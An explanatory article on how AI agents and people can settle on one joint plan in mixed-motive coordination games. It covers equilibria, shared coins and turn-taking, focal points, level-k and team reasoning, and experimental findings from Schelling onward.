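# How AI agents can agree on one joint plan when their payoffs partly diverge

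## What is the problem of agreeing on one plan when payoffs partly diverge?

A mixed-motive game is a situation in which several agents gain by coordinating but prefer different ways of doing so. Two states may both want a treaty, or two litigants an out-of-court settlement, but disagree about the terms. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has dealt with such cases since the 1950s. They can now also arise between AI agents, programs that act with some independence for a person or a company.

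Suppose a haulage company and a warehouse company each leave their planning to such an agent. A delivery works only if the truck and the dock crew turn up at the same hour. The haulier prefers the earlier of two possible schedules and the warehouse prefers the later one, but both prefer either schedule to a truck waiting at a closed dock. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) considers a similar setting, in which two companies train their systems separately and deploy them without explicit coordination. Each agent must then pick a schedule based on what it expects the other to pick.

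### Plans, payoffs and equilibria

A joint plan assigns each agent one action for them to carry out together. "Both early" and "both late" are joint plans. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one agent. The disagreement payoff is what an agent gets if the agents don't agree on a plan, which here is the value of a failed delivery.

Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, define a best response as an action that is at least as good for an agent as any other it could take, given what the others do. A joint plan is stable if it is a Nash equilibrium, in which every agent's action is a best response to the rest, so no agent gains by changing its own action alone. "Both early" is a Nash equilibrium, since a dock crew that switched to the late hour on its own would find no truck. "Both late" is one too. Both plans are also Pareto-efficient, which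 means that no other outcome is better for one agent and worse for none, so neither criterion favors one plan over the other.

Payoffs can be ordinal or cardinal. If they are ordinal, only their order matters, so 3, 2 and 0 mean the same as 100, 2 and 1. If they are cardinal, the differences matter too, so we can ask how much better one outcome is than another and calculate expected payoffs. Even with cardinal payoffs, comparing one agent's numbers with another's requires a further assumption.

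### Three payoff tables

The haulier's agent is Row, the warehouse's agent is Column, the early schedule is B and the late one is S. The letters come from the usual story for the second game below, in which two people want to go to a concert together but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. The first number in each cell is Row's payoff and the second is Column's. If the agents choose different schedules, both get 0, so 0 is the disagreement payoff throughout. The numbers come from Stastny and colleagues.

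Pure coordination:

| | Column plays B | Column plays S |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays B | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Row plays S | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Symmetric Bach or Stravinsky:

| | Column plays B | Column plays S |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays B | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Row plays S | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky:

| | Column plays B | Column plays S |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays B | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Row plays S | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

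In a pure coordination game, the agents gain by choosing the same option and do not care which one. In Osborne and Rubinstein's example, two people want to meet at any one of a stadium's gates. They can still go to different gates, but neither has a reason to resist a method that brings them to the same one.

Bach or Stravinsky, also called Battle of the Sexes, is the standard two-player example of a mixed-motive game. With payoffs of 3 and 2, the game is symmetric because swapping both the agents and the options leaves the payoff table unchanged. In the asymmetric version, moving from S to B raises Row's payoff by 2 and lowers Column's by 1. Stastny and colleagues regard the repeated asymmetric version as a minimal example of a game in which agents can fail to coordinate because they disagree about what is fair.

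In both versions, Row ranks B first, S second and a mismatch last, and Column ranks S first, B second and a mismatch last. The versions differ only in the size of the payoffs, so whatever makes the asymmetric game harder must come from that difference.

### Why best responses do not settle the matter

However carefully Row reasons in the symmetric game, its best choice depends on Column's, since it should play B if Column plays B and S if Column plays S. Row therefore needs to predict what Column will do, and Column needs to predict what Row will do. The game theorist Robert Aumann described this regress in 1987. Player 1 does its part only if it believes that Player 2 will, and that belief needs support from Player 2's belief about Player 1, and so on. Many people, Aumann wrote, will find the argument "consistent, perhaps, but hardly compelling". On this account, Nash equilibrium makes sense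 once there is a specified reason why each player knows what the others are doing, which the definition of equilibrium does not supply.

More careful reasoning does not help the agents agree. Suppose we relabel each agent's options as "insist on my favourite" and "give way". Their positions are then identical, so any argument for one to insist is equally good for the other. If both insist or both give way, they get 0. They settle on a plan only if one insists and the other gives way, and nothing in the table determines which should yield. Osborne and Rubinstein interpret the two equilibria as two conventions about who yields to whom, and they note that this interpretation is most natural when the parties differ visibly, such as in age.

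Only one equilibrium treats the two agents alike, and in it both randomise. Let *q* be the probability that Column plays B. Row then expects 3*q* from playing B and 2(1 − *q*) from playing S. Row is willing to randomise only if these are equal, which gives *q* = 2/5. Column thus plays its favourite, S, with probability 3/5, and by the same calculation Row plays B with probability 3/5. Both play B with probability 3/5 × 2/5 = 6/25, and both play S with the same probability, so they match 48% of the time. Each has an expected payoff of 3 × 2/5 = 1.2.

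That is a bad result for both, since an agent that gave way in every round to a partner that always insisted would get 2. *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026), which simulates games between learning agents and models of human players, also notes that the mixed equilibrium of its version of the game is suboptimal for both sides. In the mixed equilibrium of the asymmetric game, Row plays B with probability 2/3 and Column plays S with probability 2/3, so they match 44% of the time. Row expects about 1.33 and Column about 0.67, and each would do better under either joint plan.

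People who play such games once, without talking, do about as badly. *Normative conflict and history dependence in repeated coordination games* (Romero and Zhang, 2018) cites earlier experiments in which as many as 60% of one-shot plays ended in a mismatch.

### A shared coin and turn-taking

If both agents observe the same fair coin toss and understand that heads means B and tails means S, they always match. Each then expects a payoff of (3 + 2)/2 = 2.5, more than twice its expected payoff in the mixed equilibrium. The arrangement needs no enforcement because after heads, for example, each agent expects the other to play B, so its own best response is B.

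The gain comes from sharing the coin. If each agent tossed its own coin, they would match half the time and each would have an expected payoff of 1.25. Tossing separate coins would also be unstable, because an agent whose partner tosses a fair coin can raise its own expected payoff to 1.5 by always playing its favourite.

Game theorists call the shared-coin arrangement a correlated equilibrium. Forges and Ray (2024), in *‘Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies’*, trace the idea to a 1974 article by Aumann. In their description, a mediator draws a combination of actions from a known probability distribution and tells each player privately which action to take. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player gains by disobeying while the others obey. Forges and Ray report that a vast majority of laboratory subjects follow a mediator's recommendations, although it is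 hard to tell which of several possible reasons explains this.

A coin toss works only if both agents see the result and each expects the other to act on it, because it is also an equilibrium for both to ignore the coin and always play B. They must also read the coin the same way. If one takes heads to mean B and the other takes it to mean S, they mismatch every time. This problem is easier than the original one because, before the toss, neither agent cares which side stands for which plan. Agreeing on how to read the coin is therefore a pure coordination game.

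If the agents meet repeatedly, they can take turns instead of using a coin, playing B in one round and S in the next. Each then averages 2.5, and an agent that breaks the sequence gets 0 for that round. *The Coordination Gap* (2026) covers a closely related game, with the same payoffs of 3 and 2, in which the two agents must choose different actions to earn anything. Alternation also combines full efficiency with equal access to the better reward in that game. The agents still have to settle who goes first, which is a smaller version of the original problem. Lau and Mui (2011), in *Using turn taking to achieve intertemporal cooperation and symmetry*, analyse a strategy in which the players randomise independently at the start and take turns from then on. If they randomised as in the mixed equilibrium, they would need about two rounds on average to reach their first match, a short delay in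 a long relationship. People readily settle on turn-taking, which appeared in more than 80% of repeated symmetric games in an earlier experiment reported by Romero and Zhang.

### Why the asymmetric game has no such obvious answer

A coin or a rota is available in the asymmetric game as well, and yields 3 for Row and 1.5 for Column on average. What it lacks is the justification that it had before. In the symmetric game the fair coin gives the highest possible total, 5, and gives both agents the same. Nobody who cares about either of these things has a reason to object. In the asymmetric game the two come apart:

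| Joint plan | Row | Column | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Fair coin or turn-taking | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Always S | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Always playing B gives the highest total. Always playing S gives equal payoffs, and gives the worse-off agent more than any other plan would. The coin achieves neither the highest total nor equal payoffs, but it gives each agent its favourite half the time. Changing the coin's odds would not achieve both aims, because any chance of B makes the payoffs unequal and any chance of S lowers the total. An agent can defend each of these plans in good faith with a welfare function, a formula that scores outcomes for the group. Two developers who choose different formulas will build mismatched agents.

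Adding Row's payoffs to Column's to compare the plans, 5 against 4, is meaningful only if a unit of payoff is worth the same to both. If we measure Column's payoffs in units half as large, all of Column's numbers double, but its preferences stay the same, including its attitude to every gamble. The two joint plans then give Row and Column 4, 2 and 2, 4, so the game is symmetric and the fair coin looks as natural as it did before. The original comparison is reasonable enough for companies that count in dollars. It is much harder to justify when the payoffs stand for how strongly different people want something, and the agents may then disagree about the comparison too.

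Romero and Zhang tested what people do when these considerations conflict. They had 144 students play five repeated games each, most of them asymmetric. In a typical asymmetric game, one joint plan paid 20 to the first player and nothing to the second, the other paid 10 to the second player and nothing to the first, and each lost 1 if their choices did not match. Always playing the first plan gave the highest total. Strict alternation gave each player their preferred plan equally often, but to equalise earnings they had to play the second plan twice for every time they played the first. When such principles conflicted, the players coordinated in less than half of the cases. Most of those who succeeded equalised their payoffs or found a compromise between equality and the highest total, and very few settled on the plan with the highest total. The failure rate may overstate the difficulty of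 milder games, such as Row and Column's, because these players earned nothing under the other side's favourite plan. Still, they had dozens of rounds to find a pattern and full information about the payoffs.

### How the problem differs from a Prisoner's Dilemma

Much research on cooperation starts from a different game, the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two suspects must each decide whether to admit to a robbery. In Osborne and Rubinstein's version, each gets a payoff of 6 if both stay silent and 1 if both admit to it. If only one admits to it, that suspect gets 7 and the other gets 0. Admitting is the best response whatever the other does, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to admit, which gives each 1. Games with this structure are called social dilemmas. The suspects agree on which plan would be good for them both, but each is tempted to defect from it.

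In Bach or Stravinsky, neither agent is tempted to defect from an agreed plan. Once Column expects Row to play B, it gets 1 by playing B and 0 otherwise, so it does best to go along even if it dislikes the plan. The difficulty is in forming that expectation, so a remedy for the Prisoner's Dilemma may not work here. Agents who meet repeatedly can sustain cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma by punishing defectors, but in Bach or Stravinsky, an agent that punishes every departure from its own preferred plan may punish a partner that is cooperating by another standard.

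Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues showed the difference in *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, a 2021 working draft. They trained pairs of agents on the repeated asymmetric game with a method in which each learner takes account of its influence on the other's learning. This method was known to produce cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Agents trained together earned average payoffs of 2.69 for Row and 1.34 for Column. Each training run had produced a workable plan, but plans from separate runs were incompatible. When the researchers paired agents from separate runs, the averages fell to 1.30 and 0.70, close to the mixed equilibrium payoffs.

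Accepting whatever plan the other side proposes is sound in a pure coordination game, but it puts an agent at a disadvantage when motives are mixed. As noted in the same draft, an agent that will accept any efficient plan ends up with the one its partner insists on. In the simulations in *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics*, for example, some agents had no reason to change course when a mismatch left them with nothing, and the learning agents that faced them had to adapt.

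## How does a salient option help agents choose the same plan without talking?

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked people to solve coordination problems with a partner they could not contact. In one problem, they had to meet somewhere in New York City without having agreed on a place. In another, they had to write down the same positive number. Almost any answer would have worked if both people gave it, but many people chose the same ones, most often Grand Central Station and the number 1. Schelling called such an answer a focal point, an option that each person expects the others to choose because it stands out to all of them. Both problems are pure coordination games, so players have to form matching expectations but don't face the conflict of interest in Bach or Stravinsky.

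Schelling thought finding a focal point may depend "on imagination more than on logic". The economist Robert Sugden, in *On David Gauthier’s Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, recalls Schelling's example of a couple who lose each other in a department store. They can use any clue to find each other, as long as both recognise it as the one to follow. They might both head for the lost and found as a kind of joke, or each might work out where they would have agreed to meet if they had thought of it earlier.

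Standard game theory has no place for such clues, because it treats the names of the options as irrelevant. Sugden illustrates the problem with a story from the philosopher David Gauthier. A traveller from Leicester is due in London at a certain time, and a friend has promised to meet the train. They realise, too late to contact each other, that two trains arrive at that time, at different stations. Neither minds which train they use, but both know that the Midland line is busier. If they reason only from the payoffs, they can't distinguish between the trains, so the best they can do is choose at random and meet half the time. They would always meet if both chose the busier line because it stands out. Schelling concluded that using the clue is rational, because a theory of rational play should do at least as well as people do without it. The advice also still works when everyone knows it,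 because each person gains more from following it when more of the others do.

### What comes to mind and what marks out an answer

Suppose the truck and the dock crew must now meet at one of four loading bays, and neither agent cares which. Bays 1, 2 and 3 are on the north side of the yard, and bay 4 is alone on the south side. Bay 1 is next to the gate, so visitors tend to see it first.

An option has primary salience if it comes to mind when someone picks without trying to match anyone. It has secondary salience if people expect it to come to others' minds. Bay 1 probably has both. Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, developed a way to measure the two. Participants first pick whatever they like from a set, then try to guess what a partner picked.

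An option has Schelling salience if some rule that both agents could follow picks it out as the only answer. The rule "choose the odd one out" picks out bay 4, even if hardly anyone would choose that bay idly. Theories of focal points differ mainly in which kind of salience they start from, and in this yard they lead to different bays.

### Predicting a naive partner

In level-k reasoning, which belongs to a family of models called cognitive hierarchy theory, a level-0 player picks by primary salience, without thinking about the partner. A level-1 player assumes the partner is at level 0 and plays a best response, a level-2 player best-responds to a level-1 partner, and so on.

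Suppose a level-0 agent picks bay 1 with probability 0.4 and each other bay with probability 0.2. A level-1 agent expects to match 40% of the time at bay 1 and 20% of the time at any other bay, so it goes to bay 1. A level-2 agent expects its partner to go to bay 1, so it goes there too. Two agents at level 1 or above therefore always match, even though level-0 agents favour bay 1 only slightly.

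The result depends on the assumed behavior of level-0 agents, which the theory doesn't specify. If level-0 agents pick all four bays equally often, a level-1 agent has no reason to prefer any of them. If the two agents have different ideas of what a naive partner would do, they choose different bays even though they reason the same way.

### Reasoning as a team

In team reasoning, each player first considers what the pair should do. Sugden explains it with two footballers, one of whom is about to pass to the other. They have a 10% chance of scoring if both choose left, an 11% chance if both choose right, and no chance if they choose differently. This is a Hi-Lo game, in which the players gain by matching and agree on which match is better.

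"Both left" is a Nash equilibrium as well, even though right looks like the obvious choice. Sugden imagines a coach who tells both players to go right. One player objects that right is a good move only if the teammate goes right too, which raises the regress that Aumann described. That player is asking, "What should I do, given what I expect of my teammate?", while the coach is answering the question "What should we do?" A team reasoner asks the coach's question, finds the combination of actions that is best for the pair, and does its own part. Team reasoning goes back to a 1967 book by David Hodgson, and Sugden and the economist Michael Bacharach later developed it into a theory.

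A level-k reasoner also goes right, because with a teammate who runs at random, going right gives a 5.5% chance of a goal and going left gives 5%. We need another game to tell the theories apart, and *Testing team reasoning* (Thom, Afzal and Gold, 2022) uses one from Schelling. Two players each see the same four cards, three worth 10 and one worth 9, and earn a card's value only if both choose the same card. The cards are shuffled separately for each player, so they can't tell the tens apart. With a partner who chooses at random, a ten is worth 2.5 on average and the nine is worth 2.25, so a level-1 player takes a ten. But two players who both take a ten match only a third of the time and average about 3.3, whereas two who both take the nine get 9, so a team reasoner takes the nine.

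The option that stands out is not always the better choice. Suppose two players score only if they pick the same card, and they choose from five cards worth 10 and one card worth 1. If each picks a 10 at random, they match one time in five and average 2 each, which is more than the 1 they would each get by both picking the odd card.

Theorists disagree about whether team reasoning is a separate kind of rationality. Gauthier argued in 1975 that ordinary individual rationality needs only one extra principle: play the equilibrium that is best for everyone, if there is one. Sugden objects that this is a principle for the players as a group. A single player has reason to follow it only if the other player will too, which is what Gauthier had to show.

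Colombo and Guala (2023), in *Rational Coordination Without Beliefs*, try to avoid the regress by leaving out beliefs about the other player. A belief-less reasoner looks for the outcome that is best for both players and does its part in that outcome. They defend this method with a commonsense principle about which information is relevant to a decision, and argue that the same principle can justify some versions of team reasoning. In the footballers' game, the method leads both players to choose the right side. It doesn't select an outcome in Bach or Stravinsky, because no outcome there is best for both agents.

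### How descriptions change the options

Neither team reasoning nor belief-less reasoning is enough to solve the loading-bay problem, because a match at any of the four bays is equally good. Bacharach's variable frame theory fills this gap. In this theory, an agent chooses among the options it can describe to itself, which need not correspond one to one with the physical options.

Bacharach's own example, as Sugden presents it, is a picture of one circle and nine triangles, on which two people must mark the same shape. People who see nothing to distinguish the triangles can pick any object, pick a triangle or choose the circle. If both do the same, they match with probability 1/10, 1/9 or 1. In the yard, two agents that have not noticed the gate face a similar choice:

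| Description that both agents use | Bays it covers | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|
| Any bay | 4 | 1/4 |
| A north bay | 3 | 1/3 |
| The south bay | 1 | 1 |

These descriptions turn the pure coordination game into a Hi-Lo game in which "the south bay" is best for both travellers. The salient label now works as a payoff advantage, which a team reasoner or a belief-less reasoner can use. Sugden credits Gauthier with this idea. The travellers can see their choice as either seeking the busier line or ignoring how busy the lines are, and then both do better by seeking the busier line.

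However, this solution can fail if both agents also notice the gate. "The bay by the gate" also describes exactly one bay, so the agents would be certain to match if both used that description. They must now choose between bay 1 and bay 4, which makes their problem harder unless one description is clearly more obvious.

### What reasoning cannot do without shared labels

Each of these solutions exploits some difference between the options. Goranko, Kuusisto and Rönnholm (2017), in *Rational coordination with no communication or conventions*, prove that in some games no amount of reasoning can make up for the lack of such a difference. They study games in which the players all win or all lose. Two options are equivalent if swapping their names, along with other names where necessary, leaves the pattern of wins and losses unchanged. A structural protocol is a way of playing any such game without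 regard to names, so if it permits an option, it must also permit every equivalent one.

Suppose two players each choose between two options and win if they match. Swapping the names of the options for both players leaves the game unchanged, so a structural protocol that permits a player to choose one option must also permit the other. This holds for both players, so they can follow the protocol and still mismatch. Therefore, no structural protocol can guarantee a win.

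No structural protocol guarantees a win in a game if swapping in equivalent choices can turn any winning combination into a losing one. Goranko and colleagues also prove that a single structural protocol wins all the other games. An advance agreement helps with the unsolvable games if it uses names, but not if it refers only to the games' structure. Players who share a vocabulary with a fixed order can agree once to always play the first winning combination in alphabetical order. Two agents whose developers gave the same bays different names could not use this rule.

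Even when the options differ in structure, the players still have to use the difference in the same way. In another example from Goranko and colleagues, each player has three options, A, B and C. The players win if both choose A, or if each chooses either B or C. One sensible principle is to choose B or C, because each wins with two of the partner's three options, while A wins with only one. Another is to choose A, because it belongs to the simplest solution. The players always win if they follow the same principle and always lose if they follow different ones. Goranko and colleagues doubt that pure rationality requires either principle.

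### How well people coordinate

People are good at these games when nobody cares which option wins. *Focal Points and Payoff Information* describes salient labels as well established to be very effective in pure coordination games. Controlled experiments with money at stake, including those of Mehta and colleagues, have confirmed Schelling's informal findings. How people do it remains uncertain.

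Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010), in *Explaining Focal Points*, compared what people choose when they simply pick, when they guess what others picked and when they try to coordinate. If coordinators choose as guessers do, level-k reasoning is a natural explanation. If they switch to an option that few people guess, team reasoning looks more likely. Participants in the Netherlands saw Mannheim listed with four capital cities, Berlin, Brussels, Lisbon and Madrid. Only 17% guessed Mannheim, but 44% chose it when trying to coordinate. Participants in England saw Calais, Berlin, Paris, Prague and Rome; 51% guessed Paris and 61% chose it when trying to coordinate. The Dutch results fit team reasoning and the English ones fit cognitive hierarchy theory. Each approach worked fairly well within its own group, but a pair with one person from each group might coordinate badly.

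Later tests have not settled which theory best explains how people coordinate. The results of *Focal Points Revisited* (2017) fit team reasoning better than the simpler idea that people best respond to a partner who chooses at random. Thom and colleagues had people play card games like the one with three tens and a nine, with either a friend or a stranger. They classed 46.4% of strangers as playing a team reasoning strategy, but only 20.6% of friends. They suggest that friends may have used what they knew about each other to predict a choice. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so the result is better treated as a hypothesis to test than as a measurement.

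To compare success across games, Bardsley and colleagues used a normalised coordination index. Suppose that *n* people choose among *A* options and that *m*ⱼ of them choose option *j*. The index is

c* = *A* × Σ *m*ⱼ(*m*ⱼ − 1) / [*n*(*n* − 1)]

The sum divided by *n*(*n* − 1) is the probability that two people drawn from the group made the same choice. Multiplying this probability by *A* compares it with chance, so the index is 1 if people match only as often as they would by choosing at random, and *A* if they all choose the same option.

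Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2024), in *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points*, used the index to show a limit on people's skill. They offered students $5 for choosing the same item as a partner, and had each student shuffle a set of cards so that position could not be a clue. One set contained two little-known American presidents, James Buchanan and Franklin Pierce, and the Chinese city of Tianjin. Of 75 students, 48 chose Tianjin, 16 Buchanan and 11 Pierce. The index is 3 × (48 × 47 + 16 × 15 + 11 × 10) / (75 × 74), or about 1.41, so two students drawn at random would match 47% of the time.

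Gneezy and Rottenstreich then replaced some or all of the items with famous ones. They ran similar games with photographs of three women and one man. To test whether people could see the odd one out, they asked separate groups to find it.

| Options | Chose the odd one out to coordinate | Chose it when asked to find it | c* when coordinating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buchanan, Pierce, Tianjin | 64% | 87% | 1.41 |
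| Lincoln, Washington, Shanghai | 38% | 92% | 0.98 |
| Lincoln, Washington, Tianjin | 22% | 80% | 1.03 |
| Three unknown women, one unknown man | 57% | 87% | 1.57 |
| Three actresses, one famous actor | 35% | 82% | 1.04 |

In every set, at least 80% of people could find the odd one out. But when some of the options were famous, most people did not use it, and they matched about as often as by chance. Gneezy and Rottenstreich conclude that prominent options lead people to rely on salience instead of team reasoning, even when salience cannot single out an answer.

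With the photographs of famous people, those trying to coordinate seem to have split between two rules. Among people guessing what others had picked, 51% named the actress Jennifer Lawrence, and the index for guesses was 1.44. Two guessers would thus have agreed 36% of the time, against 26% for two people trying to coordinate. Of those trying to coordinate, 35% chose the only man, 27% chose Lawrence and the rest chose one of the other actresses. They would have done better if they had all chosen Lawrence or all chosen the man. Agents choosing between the bay by the gate and the bay on its own face a similar problem, because either rule works if both agents use it.

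The results also count against one version of variable frame theory. Bacharach assumed that people often notice the category "famous" but not the category "not famous". If so, people shown photographs of three famous actresses and an unknown man should choose the man, because he is the only male. Only 25% did, the rate expected from choosing among the four photographs at random.

In a further experiment by Gneezy and Rottenstreich, feedback improved matching only when the options stayed the same. Groups played seven rounds with changing partners and saw the whole group's choices after each round. Groups that faced the same three actors every time raised their median matching rate from 37% to 85%, mostly by moving to whichever name had been most popular at the start. The share choosing the odd one out fell from 22% to 13%. In groups that saw a new set each round, such as Honda, Toyota and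 the Pacific Ocean, the rate fell from 42% to 34%. These groups had no precedent for the later sets and did not learn a general rule that would have worked for all of them.

People who keep the same partner can learn to coordinate even when the options are new. Gneezy and Rottenstreich cite a 2012 experiment by Alberti, Sugden and Tsutsui in which pairs stayed together through many rounds of new but related pictures. Many pairs came to choose the same picture more often than chance, though the pictures they agreed on differed markedly between pairs.

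## Do focal points still work when agents prefer different plans?

Schelling expected focal points to work in mixed-motive games too. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020), in *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games*, recall his example of two army commanders who want to halt their advance without a battle but cannot talk. A river between them is an obvious place to stop, even if it leaves one side with more land. Schelling argued that the side with less land should accept the river because each side expects the other to stop there.

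Whether an agent should follow a cue to a plan it likes less depends on how likely the other agent is to follow it. Suppose a salient cue points to the plan that Column prefers. Row gets *S* if both follow the cue, a larger amount, *L*, if both choose Row's favourite plan, and nothing if they choose different plans. If Row thinks Column will follow the cue with probability *q*, Row's expected payoff is *qS* from following it and (1 − *q*)*L* from ignoring it. Row should therefore follow the cue if *q* is greater than *L*/(*L* + *S*). With payoffs of 3 and 2, Row needs to be more than 60% sure that Column will follow the cue. With payoffs of 101 and 100, just over 50% is enough. A tiny conflict of interest should therefore hardly matter when the cue is strong.

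### Skyscrapers and letters

Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, found that focal points work very differently when players prefer different plans. They first asked people in Chicago to imagine playing a game with a student from the city's university. Each player could go to the world-famous Sears Tower or to the little-known AT&T Building across the street. Each would get $100 if they chose the same building and nothing otherwise. In other versions, meeting at the Sears Tower paid Player 2 slightly more than Player 1, and meeting at the AT&T Building paid Player 1 slightly more.

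The skyscraper games were hypothetical. In a second set of games, students played for real money with an anonymous classmate, and the options were the letters X and Y. Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri (2010), in *Strategic Thinking*, give the choices in each role, from which we can calculate how often a random pair would match:

| Salient option | Its payoffs to Players 1 and 2 | Player 1 chose it | Player 2 chose it | Chance of a match |
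|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sears Tower | $100, $100 | 90% | 90% | 82% |
| Sears Tower | $100, $101 | 61% | 58% | 52% |
| Sears Tower | $100, $110 | 50% | 47% | 50% |
| X | $5, $5 | 76% | 76% | 64% |
| X | $5, $5.10 | 78% | 28% | 38% |
| X | $5, $6 | 33% | 61% | 46% |
| X | $5, $10 | 36% | 60% | 47% |

In each game with unequal payoffs, the other option swaps the two players' amounts. In the letter game, a difference of only ten cents brought the match rate below the 50% that two players would achieve by tossing coins. A player who accepted the worse side of the X plan would have given up only those ten cents. Players' actual choices earned them about $1.90 each on average, compared with about $3.18 if everyone had chosen as players did in the equal game.

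The way players mismatched also changed with the size of the gap. When the payoffs differed by ten cents, most people in both roles chose the plan their partner preferred. When they differed by $1 or $5, most people in both roles chose the plan they preferred themselves. The hypothetical skyscraper games did not show this reversal.

### How ten cents can cause a mismatch

Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich explain the reversal with level-k reasoning, in which each player responds to a partner who thinks one step less. They assume that level-0 players favour the salient label when payoffs are equal, but slightly favour whichever option pays them more when payoffs differ, regardless of the label.

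Suppose that a level-0 player picks the better-paid option with probability 0.52. Player 1 is better paid at Y and Player 2 at X. A level-1 Player 1 therefore expects Player 2 to choose X 52% of the time and compares the two options as follows:

| Payoffs | Expected from X | Expected from Y | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 and $5.10 | 5 × 0.52 = $2.60 | 5.10 × 0.48 = $2.45 | X, the partner's favourite |
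| $5 and $6 | 5 × 0.52 = $2.60 | 6 × 0.48 = $2.88 | Y, the player's own favourite |
| $5 and $10 | 5 × 0.52 = $2.60 | 10 × 0.48 = $4.80 | Y, the player's own favourite |

Player 2 faces the same calculation with the letters swapped. With a ten-cent gap, the partner's slight lean matters more than the extra money, so level-1 players in both roles give way, but with a larger gap the money matters more and both insist. Two level-1 players therefore mismatch in either case. Level-2 players expect this and do the opposite, so two of them also mismatch. A pair matches only if it contains one player of each level.

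If 70% of players are at level 1 and 30% at level 2, the model predicts that with a ten-cent gap, 70% of Players 1 and 30% of Players 2 choose X. In fact, 78% and 28% did. For the larger gaps, it predicts 30% of Players 1 and 70% of Players 2, close to what people did. The predicted match rate is 42% in all three cases.

The model fits well but has to be tuned. Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri calculate that it produces the reversal only if the level-0 player picks the better-paid option with a probability between 0.505 and 0.545. Below that range, level-1 players would insist even over ten cents, and above it they would still give way over a dollar. The model also predicts that everyone chooses X when payoffs are equal, but about a quarter of people did not.

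A further prediction, which is easier to test, is that no label can lift the match rate above 50% once payoffs differ, if labels only break ties between equal payoffs and both roles have the same mix of reasoners. Let *v* be the share of players in each role who insist. A pair matches if one insists and the other gives way. The probability of this is 2*v*(1 − *v*), which is at most one half.

### Raising the stakes

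Players might ignore a useful label because they have too little to gain from thinking about it. Parravano and Poulsen (2015), in *Stake Size and the Power of Focal Points in Coordination Games*, expected people to think harder when more money was at stake. They had 288 students make a single choice between slips of paper marked A and B. In the equal game, two players who chose the same letter each received £0.50, £5 or £15, depending on the stake size. In the unequal game, matching on A paid Player 2 a fifth more than Player 1, and matching on B did the reverse.

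| Lower payoff for a match | Chose A, equal payoffs | Chance of a match | Players 1 and 2 who chose A, unequal payoffs | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £0.50 | 85% | 75% | 54%, 46% | 50% |
| £5 | 83% | 72% | 50%, 42% | 50% |
| £15 | 98% | 96% | 46%, 54% | 50% |

Higher stakes made the label almost perfectly effective when payoffs were equal but had no effect when they were unequal. At any stake, a disfavoured player must be at least 6/11, or about 55%, confident that the other player will follow the label before following it too, because multiplying all the payoffs by the same number leaves *L*/(*L* + *S*) unchanged. Level-k predictions stay the same for the same reason. The lack of a stakes effect in the unequal games fits these predictions, but the rise from 72% to 96% in the equal games does not.

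The individual choices support level-k reasoning less than the match rates do. With payoffs of £5 and £6, the version that fits the letter games predicts that 30% of Players 1 and 70% of Players 2 choose A. Parravano and Poulsen observed 50% and 42%, and they could not distinguish the choices from coin tosses in any of the unequal games. Their experiment had only 24 people in each role at each stake, so it could have missed a modest lean, but it shows no sign of the strong insistence on one's own preferred option that the model predicts.

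Even in the equal game, the benefit of high stakes depended on how the researchers presented the money. Poulsen and Saral (2018), in *Coordination and focality under gain-loss framing*, gave players a £30 voucher and told them they would lose £15 if they matched and all £30 if they did not. The final amounts were the same as in the £15 game, but the match rate was 74% instead of 96%. More players reported choosing at random, and fewer mentioned that A stood out.

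### Dividing objects on a table

In the skyscraper and letter games, both players choose from the same list and must pick the same item. Many real disputes are instead about who gets which object. In *Focal points in tacit bargaining problems*, Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2013) designed a game about dividing objects and found that cues could still work when interests conflict.

Two players see a nine-by-nine grid with a base for each player and scattered discs worth money. Without communicating, each player claims any number of discs. If both claim any of the same discs, neither earns anything. Otherwise, each earns the value of the discs they claimed.

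With two discs of different value, the game is a version of Bach or Stravinsky. Claiming nothing earns nothing, and claiming both discs can earn anything only if the other player claims none. The remaining option is to claim one disc, and both players would prefer the more valuable one. In some layouts, each base has one disc near it, which suggests that each player should take the nearer disc. In others, both discs are equally far from the two bases, so position helps much less.

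Isoni and colleagues measured success by players' expected earnings as a share of the money available. When the discs had equal values, the near-disc layout raised this share from 46.7% to 84.4%. The results for unequal discs appear below, along with how confident the player beside the less valuable disc must be to settle for it.

| Disc values | Left and right players who claimed the near disc | Share earned, near-disc layout | Share earned, neutral layout | Confidence needed |
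|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 5 | 76%, 78% | 64.8% | 48.6% | 55% |
| 8 and 3 | 66%, 62% | 51.4% | 45.7% | 73% |
| 10 and 1 | 66%, 52% | 36.9% | 35.0% | 91% |

The near-disc layout helped significantly in the first two games but not in the third. When the discs were worth 6 and 5, players did better than the level-k model's 50% ceiling, and much better than players of the letter game with payoffs of $6 and $5. At least three-quarters of the players claimed the near disc, so the disfavoured player was right to settle for the less valuable disc.

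With values of 8 and 3, a disfavoured player who correctly predicted the others would have ignored the cue. If 66% of favoured players claim the near disc, settling for the 3 is worth 3 × 0.66 = 1.98 on average, while reaching for the 8 is worth 8 × 0.34 = 2.72. This calculation can explain why cues lose their effect when the payoff gap is large, but not why they fail when it is only ten cents. In that case the disfavoured player needs just 50.5% confidence that the other will follow the cue, and 76% of people choose X when payoffs are equal.

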